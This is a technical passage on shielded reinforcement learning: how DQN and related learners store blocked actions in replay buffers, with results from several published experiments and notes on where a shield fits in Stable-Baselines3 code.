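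The pendulum is a clearer test because its standard benchmark reward is never positive, so a blocked action whose estimate stays near 0 would look attractive. The DQN with executed records still scored −0.07, with an intervention rate of zero. The likely reason is generalisation. The shield blocks a given push only in some states, and records from states where it allows that push can also lower the estimate in states where it blocks it. Generalisation might not help with an action that the shield blocks in almost every state where the action is relevant.

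### The substitute changes what the record does

Krasowski and colleagues also tested a fail-safe controller as the source of substitute actions, but only with proposed-action and fictitious records. For discrete PPO on the quadrotor, this gives three substitution rules that can each be compared with and without a penalty. The table shows the reward, with the intervention rate in brackets.

| Substitute | Proposed-action record | Fictitious record |
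|---|---|---|
| random safe action | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) |
| fail-safe controller | −0.34 (41%) | −0.19 (1%) |
| nearest safe action | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) |

Without a penalty, random substitutes led to a policy that rarely needed the shield, while the other two rules led to policies that needed it on almost half of all steps. The penalty nearly eliminated interventions in every case, so it made the most difference under the other two rules, where the shield chose substitutes systematically. This is expected if a poor substitute discourages the agent from proposing unsafe actions and a reasonable one does not. The rewards fit this explanation less well, because even with the penalty, the other two rules earned less reward than random replacement.

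These results are for PPO. The DQN shows a similar but weaker pattern on the quadrotor. With proposed-action records, its intervention rate was zero under random replacement and 12% under projection, and adding the penalty reduced the 12% to zero. A designer who reads that proposed-action records work well should therefore check how the shield in that experiment chose its substitutes. Random replacement will not always give the best results. In an energy management study that Krasowski and colleagues cite, a fail-safe controller did better than random safe actions.

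The benchmark used a constant penalty, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning, or that the penalty might fail if the learner exploits the reward in an unintended way. The two stabilisation tasks are also a narrow basis for a general rule. Once a pendulum is upright or a quadrotor is hovering, a good controller has little reason to go near the edge of the safe set. In a task where the best route runs along that edge, such as overtaking in traffic, the learner would have to distinguish allowed from blocked actions much more often, so the choice of record might matter more.

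Krasowski and colleagues also did not test a trained learner without the shield. A rate of exactly zero would mean that those episodes would have gone the same way without it. But the reported rates are rounded, so 0.00 could mean any rate below 0.5%, or up to one blocked proposal in every 200 steps. A single such proposal does almost no harm with the shield on but could crash the quadrotor without it.

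## Experiments on whether the learner stops proposing blocked actions

A policy can earn a high reward with a shield and almost none without it. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure of eight. Their shield executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. On a blocked step, the program stores the proposed action with the substitute's outcome and subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight α times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. The stored record is the observed form of a fictitious record.

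They trained five networks for each weight and tested them from 100 starting states, with and without the shield. The highest possible return is 250.

| Penalty weight α | Return with the shield | Return without the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Weights of 0.1 and 10 give nearly the same return with the shield on, but with it off, the weight of 10 gives about 19 times the return of the smaller weight.

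In a table, any positive penalty of this form would be enough. The smallest weight probably failed here because a squared penalty almost vanishes near the edge of the safe set. With α = 0.1, the penalty for a correction of size 0.1 is only 0.001, while the reward for a single step can be 1. Training noise can easily hide such a small difference.

Every policy broke the safety limits without the shield, although larger weights led to fewer violations. The return doesn't show these violations, because a drone that follows the figure of eight exactly leaves the permitted area, which is 5% smaller.

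PPO is on-policy, so this experiment cannot determine which action a DQN should store, but it does show why reward under the shield is a poor measure of the agent's dependence on the shield. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that SAC lost no final performance when it trained behind a sufficiently permissive shield. That result is encouraging for a system that keeps its shield, but SAC could have reached the same return with many blocked proposals or with none.

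### A fictitious record for each blocked proposal

The most direct test with a DQN is in Zoon's TU Delft master's thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). Zoon trained a double DQN in the CARLA driving simulator. A double DQN chooses the best next action with one network and estimates that action's value with the other, which reduces overestimation.

The thesis introduces two shields. The first predicts the state an action leads to and checks whether that state is safe. The learner ranks all its actions by estimated value, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. The second shield compares the learner's proposed action with the one a cautious driving policy would choose, and allows a larger difference in safer situations.

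In the harder of two tasks, the car drives in a single lane with traffic. The learner observes its own speed, the distance to the car ahead and that car's speed. Every 1.5 seconds it picks one of eleven settings between full brake and full throttle. The reward is the car's speed as a fraction of its maximum speed, or −1 for a collision.

When the shield blocks action a in state s, the program stores an executed record and the fictitious record (s, a, −1, s), which it marks as the end of the episode. These are paired records in the ending form, with a penalty of 1.

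That penalty is large enough for this task because ordinary rewards are never negative. Every allowed action is therefore worth at least 0 under the shield, and a blocked action is worth −1.

Zoon compared this method with an altered loss function and with a control that stored only executed records. All three used the shield that checks predicted states. Zoon trained five networks per method for 1,000 episodes, and each then drove 100 test episodes. The table gives means and standard deviations.

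| Training method | Shield during the test | Collisions per km | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| paired records | off | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 6.0 ± 0.4 |
| altered loss | off | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 7.0 ± 0.2 |
| executed records only | off | 1.1 ± 1.8 | 5.2 ± 3.6 |
| executed records only | on | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 6.5 ± 0.7 |

The control drove well while the shield was on, but at the end of training the shield still blocked about a third of its proposals. In the quadrotor benchmark, by contrast, the shield overrode a DQN with executed records on at most 1% of steps.

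Generalisation between states may explain both results. For the quadrotor, it seems to have lowered the estimates for blocked actions. On an open road, the shield allows full throttle, which earns the most reward, so the network learns to value it highly. No executed record includes full throttle close behind another car, so nothing corrects the network if it values full throttle highly there too. Zoon similarly concludes that the control learns to speed up and relies on the shield to avoid danger.

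With paired records, the shield blocked under 3% of proposals throughout training. The rate rose for roughly the first 400 episodes, as the learner found that higher speed brought more reward, and then fell. Fictitious records therefore made up less than 3% of the buffer, which was enough to change the policy. The buffer could hold 50,000 records and training lasted at most 20,000 steps, so the program never discarded any fictitious records.

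Zoon saved each network after 800, 900 and 1,000 episodes and kept the best version, because a network might forget how to avoid collisions after a few training batches that happened to contain none.

The zeros in the table are counts of collisions, not of blocked proposals. In the traffic task, the shield was still blocking some actions when training ended, and a cautious shield blocks some actions that would have been safe. The test was also fairly short. At 6 m/s and at most 30 seconds per episode, 500 episodes cover no more than 90 km. A policy that crashes on average once every 30 km would have about a 5% chance of driving that far without a crash.

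Even so, learning from paired records worked better than learning from real crashes. A double DQN trained without a shield still had 0.2 collisions per km in its final test. Zoon suggests two reasons. First, the shield also blocks actions that would not directly cause a collision, so the learner may become more careful. Second, the shield blocks actions more often than an unshielded car crashes, so the learner gets more examples of danger.

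### Changing the loss instead of the buffer

The altered loss function leaves the reward alone and adds a second term to the usual squared error:

Loss = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Q(s, i))² + λ Σ over blocked i of e^(βQ(s, i)) / Σⱼ e^(βQ(s, j))

In this formula, n is the number of actions and yᵢ is the target for action i. The fraction is a *softmax*, which converts the estimates into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives the highest estimate the largest share. The second term is the combined share of the blocked actions. The constant λ sets the weight of this term, and β sets how strongly the shares favour high estimates.

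In state A of the running example, suppose that "walk" and "jump" both have an estimate of 9, "wait" has 8.1, and β is 1. The agent then proposes the blocked "jump" 42% of the time. If the estimate for "jump" falls to 5, the agent proposes it 1.3% of the time.

Like the frontier loss of Seurin and colleagues, this term compares estimates with each other and so avoids the negative-reward trap. The frontier loss drops to zero once the gap reaches a set margin, but the softmax term always pushes the blocked actions' estimates down somewhat.

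That pressure is weak when an estimate is badly wrong. If "jump" has an estimate of 20, its share is 99.998%, and a small reduction in the estimate barely changes that share. The push on the estimate is then about 10,000 times weaker than when "jump" and "walk" have equal estimates. The term can keep a blocked action from overtaking the allowed ones, but it may be too weak to bring down one that is already far ahead. A fictitious record doesn't have this problem, because its squared error grows with the mistake.

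In the test, the altered loss produced driving 1 m/s faster than paired records did, a large difference compared with the variation between runs. One possible reason is that a target of −1 for full throttle near another car also lowers the estimate for full throttle at slightly larger, permitted distances, whereas the altered loss only requires the blocked action to rank lower.

But one run with the altered loss failed when its loss stopped being a valid number, and Zoon replaced it with a new run. The average speed of 7.0 m/s therefore excludes one failure in six attempts. Paired records also led to fewer interventions throughout training, and Zoon chose them for the main comparison of the two shields because they worked consistently.

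### Penalising every blocked action in Snake

The informed shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* penalises every blocked action in a state, including those the learner did not propose. The task is a two-player version of Snake, in which a DQN steers one snake through a network of corridors. That snake wins by eating all its apples before its opponent does, or by making the opponent crash into it.

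At each crossing, the shield estimates how likely each corridor is to lead to a collision soon, and blocks those whose risk exceeds a threshold. With a plain shield, the learner updates only its estimate for the executed action. With an informed shield, it also receives a reward of −100 for each blocked corridor. The paper does not specify a next state for these extra updates. If they treat the blocked action as ending the episode, −100 is low enough to avoid the negative-reward trap, because the penalty for losing the game is no larger.

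The experiment compares two reward designs:

- The cautious design gives 30 for an apple, 100 for winning by eating apples, and −100 for a loss or a tie. It gives nothing for making the opponent crash.
- The reckless design gives 10 for an apple, 100 for a win, −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie, so the learner has more reason to cut off its opponent.

For each design, the DQN trained for 270,000 steps in four settings: without a shield, with a plain shield at a risk threshold of 1%, and with informed shields at thresholds of 1% and 50%. Every 10,000 steps, the current policy played 1,000 games without a shield.

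Under both designs, the learner without a shield in training crashed least in these games. With the cautious design, the strict informed shield led to far fewer crashes than the plain one, but the lenient informed shield did not. For the reckless design, the paper also gives the number of wins in 1,000 games after training:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 870 | 913 |
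| plain shield, 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| informed shield, 1% threshold | 776 | 919 |
| informed shield, 50% threshold | 741 | 925 |

When the policies are tested without the shield, the one trained with the plain shield wins 172 fewer times than the one trained without a shield. Training with the strict informed shield closes 78 wins of that gap. When they are tested with the shield, all four policies perform about equally well, and chance could explain the remaining differences. The paper does not report how much results vary between training runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

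These results seem to conflict with the driving experiment, where learning from paired records worked better than learning from real crashes. The paper suggests that the penalty may interfere with learning because it falls on actions that could lead to a collision later rather than those that cause one immediately. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the driving shield also intervenes before a crash and the learner performed well there.

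Which actions the shield blocks is probably harder to learn in Snake than in the driving task. The shield's decision in Snake depends on the positions of two long bodies and a forecast of the opponent's moves, whereas in the driving task it depends on three numbers that the learner observes directly.

A second difference is that a shielded snake has little practice at escaping from positions where a crash is close, because it rarely gets into them. Without the shield, a single bad choice can put it in one. An unshielded learner has trained on many such positions. A fictitious record can discourage the first mistake, but it contains no information about the states that follow.

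This may also be why the reckless design widened the gap between shielded and unshielded training. A snake that hunts its opponent needs to judge dangerous positions well, while a cautious one can mostly avoid them.

### Penalties that also end the run

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger effect with DDPG. The learner must balance a pendulum on a cart by setting a motor's voltage. A shield hands control to a simpler backup controller if the proposed action is *unrecoverable*, meaning it would lead to a state from which the backup could not guarantee safety.

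The experiment compared two training methods for a million steps each. In the first, the program stores an executed record, which is the backup controller's action with its outcome, and the run continues. In the second, the program stores the blocked proposal with a penalty, ends the run safely and does not train on the actions that end it.

Each policy was tested from the same 1,000 random states. A run ended after 500 steps or as soon as the policy proposed an unrecoverable action, without the shield stepping in. When the learner had stored the executed actions, all 1,000 runs ended in an unrecoverable proposal, after 15 steps on average, whereas none did when it had stored its own proposals with a penalty. Using random safe actions as substitutes, instead of the backup controller's actions, also led to 1,000 failures. TRPO, an on-policy method, gave the same counts.

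Counting whole runs makes the contrast look larger than a per-step rate would. A policy that proposes a blocked action on 1% of steps has a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 500 steps. But a first failure after 15 steps suggests a rate of about 7%, which is still high.

The larger problem is that the two methods differ in more than the stored action. The penalised learner also restarted from a random state after every blocked proposal, so it may have visited a wider range of states than the other learner, which continued under the backup controller.

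The end of the episode probably also accounts for most of the record's effect on the learner. In the reward formula that Phan and colleagues give for the pendulum, an unrecoverable action earns 0 and an ordinary step earns up to 10, so the "penalty" is not negative. With a discount factor of 0.99, balancing the pendulum for a long time is worth nearly 1,000, while an unrecoverable proposal is worth 0 because its record ends the episode and no later rewards are added.

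A program can get this effect without ending the run by marking only the fictitious record as final, storing the executed record beside it and letting the learner continue, as Zoon did. Phan and colleagues did not test that combination, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the record from that of the restarts.

### What carries over to a DQN

If DDPG's critic trains only on executed actions, no training record lowers its value estimate for a blocked proposal, and the actor can drift into the blocked region and stay there. A DQN trained only on executed actions also lacks records of blocked proposals, and the one-in-three intervention rate in the driving control shows that this can be a problem for a DQN too.

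The remedy can be simpler for a DQN, though, because a program can mask its blocked actions. DDPG's actor outputs a single action, so there is no list to filter. Penalties also need to achieve less in a DQN, which doesn't need estimates that slope back towards the safe actions. The contrast between 1,000 failures and none is therefore weak evidence of how much a DQN would gain.

Another idea from Phan and colleagues may transfer more directly. If the designer has a model of the environment, the program can simulate the blocked action for one step and store the simulated next state instead of the one the substitute action led to. They used this method to retrain a DDPG policy that drives a rover between obstacles to a target. If the model is accurate, the record correctly describes the original problem except for the penalty, so a DQN could also use it.

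The rover's reward is −20,000 for a blocked proposal. For an ordinary step, it is −1 minus 20 times the distance to the target in metres. The rover starts at most about 7 metres away, where the reward is about −142 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there forever would give a discounted total of about −14,200, so the penalty is large enough to discourage a blocked proposal even if its record ends the episode.

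After about 71,000 retraining updates, the number of test runs with a blocked proposal fell from 100 to 8 in 1,000, and the number in which the rover reached its target rose from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training reduced the runs with a blocked proposal only from 100 to 78. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to the states used in retraining, which are concentrated near the shield's boundary and include more blocked proposals. The program also added random noise to the proposals it stored, which gave the learner a wider range of actions to learn from.

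In a broader comparison, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 learners, using ten random seeds and either PPO or SAC, which is off-policy like DQN but has an actor. They varied the type of shield, the penalties and whether the learner knew about the correction. They tested the policies both with and without the shield. They conclude that training with a shield always carries a risk of dependence on it, and that on-policy learners benefit more from this training than off-policy learners.

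They also found that agents learned best with shields that check a safe set defined in advance and hand control to a backup controller. This fits the theory for agents that store the action they proposed. In that theory, a poor substitute discourages the agent from proposing blocked actions, while the smallest possible correction can leave a blocked action tied in value with its substitute. Other causes are possible.

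## What published systems and software store

Most published shields store the outcome of a blocked step under the action the learner proposed. Krasowski and colleagues list 17 general-purpose methods that replace an unsafe action or project it onto the safe set, and they report what 13 of them store.

| Record | Replacement methods | Projection methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| proposed-action | 2 | 3 | 5 |
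| fictitious (substitute's outcome with a penalty) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| executed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| paired | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the other four methods, one has its own special learning algorithm, one adds the shield only after training, and two have no entry.

Only three of the 13 methods use discrete actions, as a DQN does, and each of those has a different label. The count therefore mostly reflects learners with continuous actions.

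At least two of the labels are also doubtful. Alshiekh and colleagues' method is labeled "executed", but it also updates the blocked action. Gros and colleagues' method is labeled "proposed-action", but they do not discuss storing the proposed action. Without these two, the count is four proposed-action, six fictitious and one executed. Labels are best checked against the papers' algorithms before anyone relies on them.

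Even a correct count would show only which records are common, and common choices may not have been tested. The table has no column for the learning algorithm, although the choice of record affected PPO far more than the DQN in the benchmark. The entries are also not all independent. Two are 2022 papers with the same first author, verification method and two test systems, though only one adds a penalty. Some designers may also have had no particular reason for their choice, because standard software determines what is stored.

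### Where the shield sits in the code

Stable-Baselines3 is a Python library of reinforcement learning algorithms. Its DQN shares a data-collection loop with SAC and TD3, which appears in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.off_policy_algorithm*. On each step, the loop does three things:

1. It calls `_sample_action`, which returns one action for the environment and one for the replay buffer. With discrete actions, the two are the same.
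2. It sends the environment's action to `env.step` and receives a reward, a next state, an end-of-episode flag and a dictionary of extra information.
3. It stores the buffer's action with that reward, next state and flag.

The program determines which action to store before the environment responds. Many shields sit in an *environment wrapper*, a layer of code around the environment that intercepts calls to `env.step`. The shield can replace the action before it reaches the environment, but the training loop still stores the proposed action. This produces a proposed-action record, even if nobody chose to use one. If the wrapper also subtracts a penalty from the reward, the result is a fictitious record in the observed form.

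If the designer puts the shield inside `_sample_action` instead, both actions are the substitute, and the loop stores an executed record. For the first 100 steps by default, `_sample_action` draws actions at random without calling `predict`, the function that normally chooses them, so a shield inside `predict` would leave those steps unprotected.

A designer can also keep the shield in a wrapper and return the executed action through the extra information. Stable-Baselines3 passes this dictionary to the replay buffer and lets the user supply a custom buffer class. In simplified form, the code looks like this:

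```
# In the environment wrapper; s is the current state
def step(a):
    b = a if shield.allows(s, a) else shield.substitute(s, a)
    s_next, r, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(b)
    info["executed_action"] = b
    s = s_next
    return s_next, r, terminated, truncated, info

# In the custom replay buffer
def add(s, s_next, a, r, done, infos):
    b = [info["executed_action"] for info in infos]
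    standard_add(s, s_next, b, r, done, infos)
```

The buffer receives a list of dictionaries because the library can run several copies of the environment at once. The wrapper should add its entry to the existing dictionary rather than create a new one, because the library also reads the final state of a finished episode from it. With continuous actions, the buffer must rescale b to between −1 and 1, as the library does for the actions it stores.

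To store paired records, the buffer can call `standard_add` a second time whenever a and b differ, passing the blocked action and its invented outcome. If the agent uses *n-step returns*, an option that builds each target from the rewards of several consecutive steps, an invented record in the middle of the sequence would corrupt the sum. The library turns off its automatic n-step setting and prints a warning when the user supplies a custom buffer. A designer who turns the setting back on has to keep the invented records out of the sequence.

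The code above changes only which action the program stores. Each algorithm computes its targets in a separate training function, where an ordinary DQN still takes the maximum over all actions. A designer who only switches from proposed-action to executed-action records may make learning worse, because frozen estimates for blocked actions can then enter the target. The wrapper can return the list of allowed actions in the same dictionary, but to mask the target, the designer also has to store that list and rewrite the training function to use it.

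### What shielding libraries do

TempestPy, Pranger and Könighofer's library, has two wrappers for Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning environments. `PreShieldWrapper` puts the shield before the learner, and `PostShieldWrapper` puts it after. An unmodified Stable-Baselines3 DQN used with `PostShieldWrapper` would store the actions it proposed, even when the shield replaces them.

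Pranger and Könighofer do not discuss replay buffers. Their experiments use PPO and a version of PPO that accepts a mask, neither of which has a replay buffer. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which they also co-wrote, advises crediting the shield's action. A standard DQN combined with their wrapper credits the agent's proposed action instead, unless the program passes the executed action back.

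`PreShieldWrapper` would avoid the mismatch, but the data-collection loop in Stable-Baselines3 calls `predict` without a mask, so a DQN user would have to add masking to both action selection and the target. Using a post-shield takes much less work, so proposed-action records are probably more common than they would be if designers chose a record deliberately.

Other tools place the shield between the learner and the environment. In the tutorial *Probabilistic Shielding MiniPacman*, the learner proposes probabilities for the game's actions, along with safety bounds for the states that may follow. In one example, three actions carry risks of 2%, 8% and 20%, and the total risk may not exceed 10%. A proposal to take the riskiest action with certainty breaks this limit, so the wrapper changes the proposal to a safer mix of actions before the game advances. The wrapper also reports how much it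 changed the proposed bounds, and a designer could use that amount as a penalty.

AVS Lab is more explicit about the choice in its tutorial on training a satellite's scheduler behind a shield. It explains that the policy update can use the replacement action but doesn't have to, that the tutorial's script doesn't use it, and that penalizing corrections is optional.

### Two buffers for one step

A program that trains two learners on the same step can store a different record for each. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a *task policy* to earn reward and a *recovery policy* to get the robot out of danger. A *safety critic* estimates the time-discounted probability that an action will lead to a violation. If the estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

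After each step, the program writes to two datasets:

| Dataset | Action | Outcome | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| task | proposed | reward and next state | task policy |
| recovery | executed | next state and whether a violation occurred | recovery policy and safety critic |

The safety critic needs the executed action to learn what actions really do. The task policy learns in the shielded problem, where a risky proposal leads to whatever the recovery policy does next. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that a task policy trained on executed actions would not connect its proposal with the result, and might keep making the same unsafe proposal.

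They also tested this in a simulated task where a robot arm has to grasp and lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. When they trained the task policy on executed actions instead of proposed ones, the robot rarely completed the task. This is better evidence than an entry in a survey because it compares two records in the same system. But the task policy was SAC, not a DQN, and the test did not include a penalty or paired records.

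The safety critic also has a gap in its data, because executed records contain few of the actions that the shield rates as too risky. Thananjeyan and colleagues fill this gap with examples of real violations, collected under controlled conditions before training. They used 20,000 recorded steps for the block task, though 1,000 also gave good performance. The system did much worse without pretraining on such data.

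The safety critic and the recovery policy keep learning, so the shield changes during training and old task records describe an earlier version of it. The system still performed well, but the experiments did not measure how much harm the outdated records did.

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, also keep two buffers, but for a different reason. A task agent and a safety agent learn from the same steps, each with its own reward. The safety agent's reward is at most 1 per step and increases with the system's distance from the unsafe region, with a large penalty for entering that region. Once the system enters it, the safety agent's buffer stores no more data until the next episode, while the task agent's buffer continues to fill.

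The filter operates only after training. If the safety agent's Q-value for a proposed action is at or below a threshold, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest safety value. During training, every proposed action is executed, so the two buffers always record the same action. The system is therefore not an example of any of the four records, although it has a shield, a replay buffer and, in its test on a soft robotic limb, a DQN.

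This arrangement keeps the data simple, but it allows violations during training and may reduce reward afterwards. In a simulated car task, Sue and colleagues report an average return of 46 for the unfiltered task policy, which stayed safe in about 2% of episodes, and 7 for the filtered policy, which was always safe. Some loss is unavoidable because the shortest route to the goal crosses the forbidden area, but the task agent also couldn't learn how the filter would respond to its proposals.

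### Why the advice and the practice differ

Ghoshana Bista's 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning* advises training the critic on the executed action. Only two of the 13 published methods counted above do so, and Thananjeyan and colleagues found that using executed actions ruined their task policy. These results conflict with the textbook's advice less than they appear to, because switching to records of executed actions also requires changing the target.

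Two recent systems make both changes. *SAFTER* (2026) uses SAC and stores the action that the shield outputs. To compute a target, it also passes the policy's proposed action for the next state through the shield, so the critic only has to evaluate actions that the shield would execute. In the running example, if the shield substitutes "walk" for "jump", the target for waiting is the same as with a masked maximum.

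*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) describes a way to avoid calling the shield during training. The aim is a policy for several robots that can work without the shield, so a value that credits an unsafe proposal with the substitute's outcome would be misleading. The program stores executed actions and learns from them with *implicit Q-learning*, a method from offline learning that never takes a maximum over unrecorded actions. It estimates the value of a state from the recorded actions alone, using a loss that treats errors in the two directions differently:

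ℓ(z) = |τ − 1[z < 0]| z²

Here z is the value of a recorded action minus the estimated value of the state, 1[z < 0] equals 1 if z is negative and 0 otherwise, and τ is a number between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.9, an action better than the estimate counts nine times as much as one equally far below it. If the buffer contains "walk" (worth 9) and "wait" (worth 8.1) equally often in state A, the estimate settles at 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 8.1 = 8.91, close to the value of the best recorded action. A frozen estimate of 20 for "jump" has no effect, because "jump" is not in the buffer. The program then trains the policy to imitate the executed actions, with more weight on the better ones and on those from steps where the shield intervened.

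The failed variant in the block task probably lacked a change of this kind. SAC normally computes its targets from the policy's own proposals. If only executed actions are stored, the targets would depend on value estimates for risky proposals, and the agent would have no data to correct those estimates. Relabelling the actions solved this by adding records of those proposals, without changing the target.
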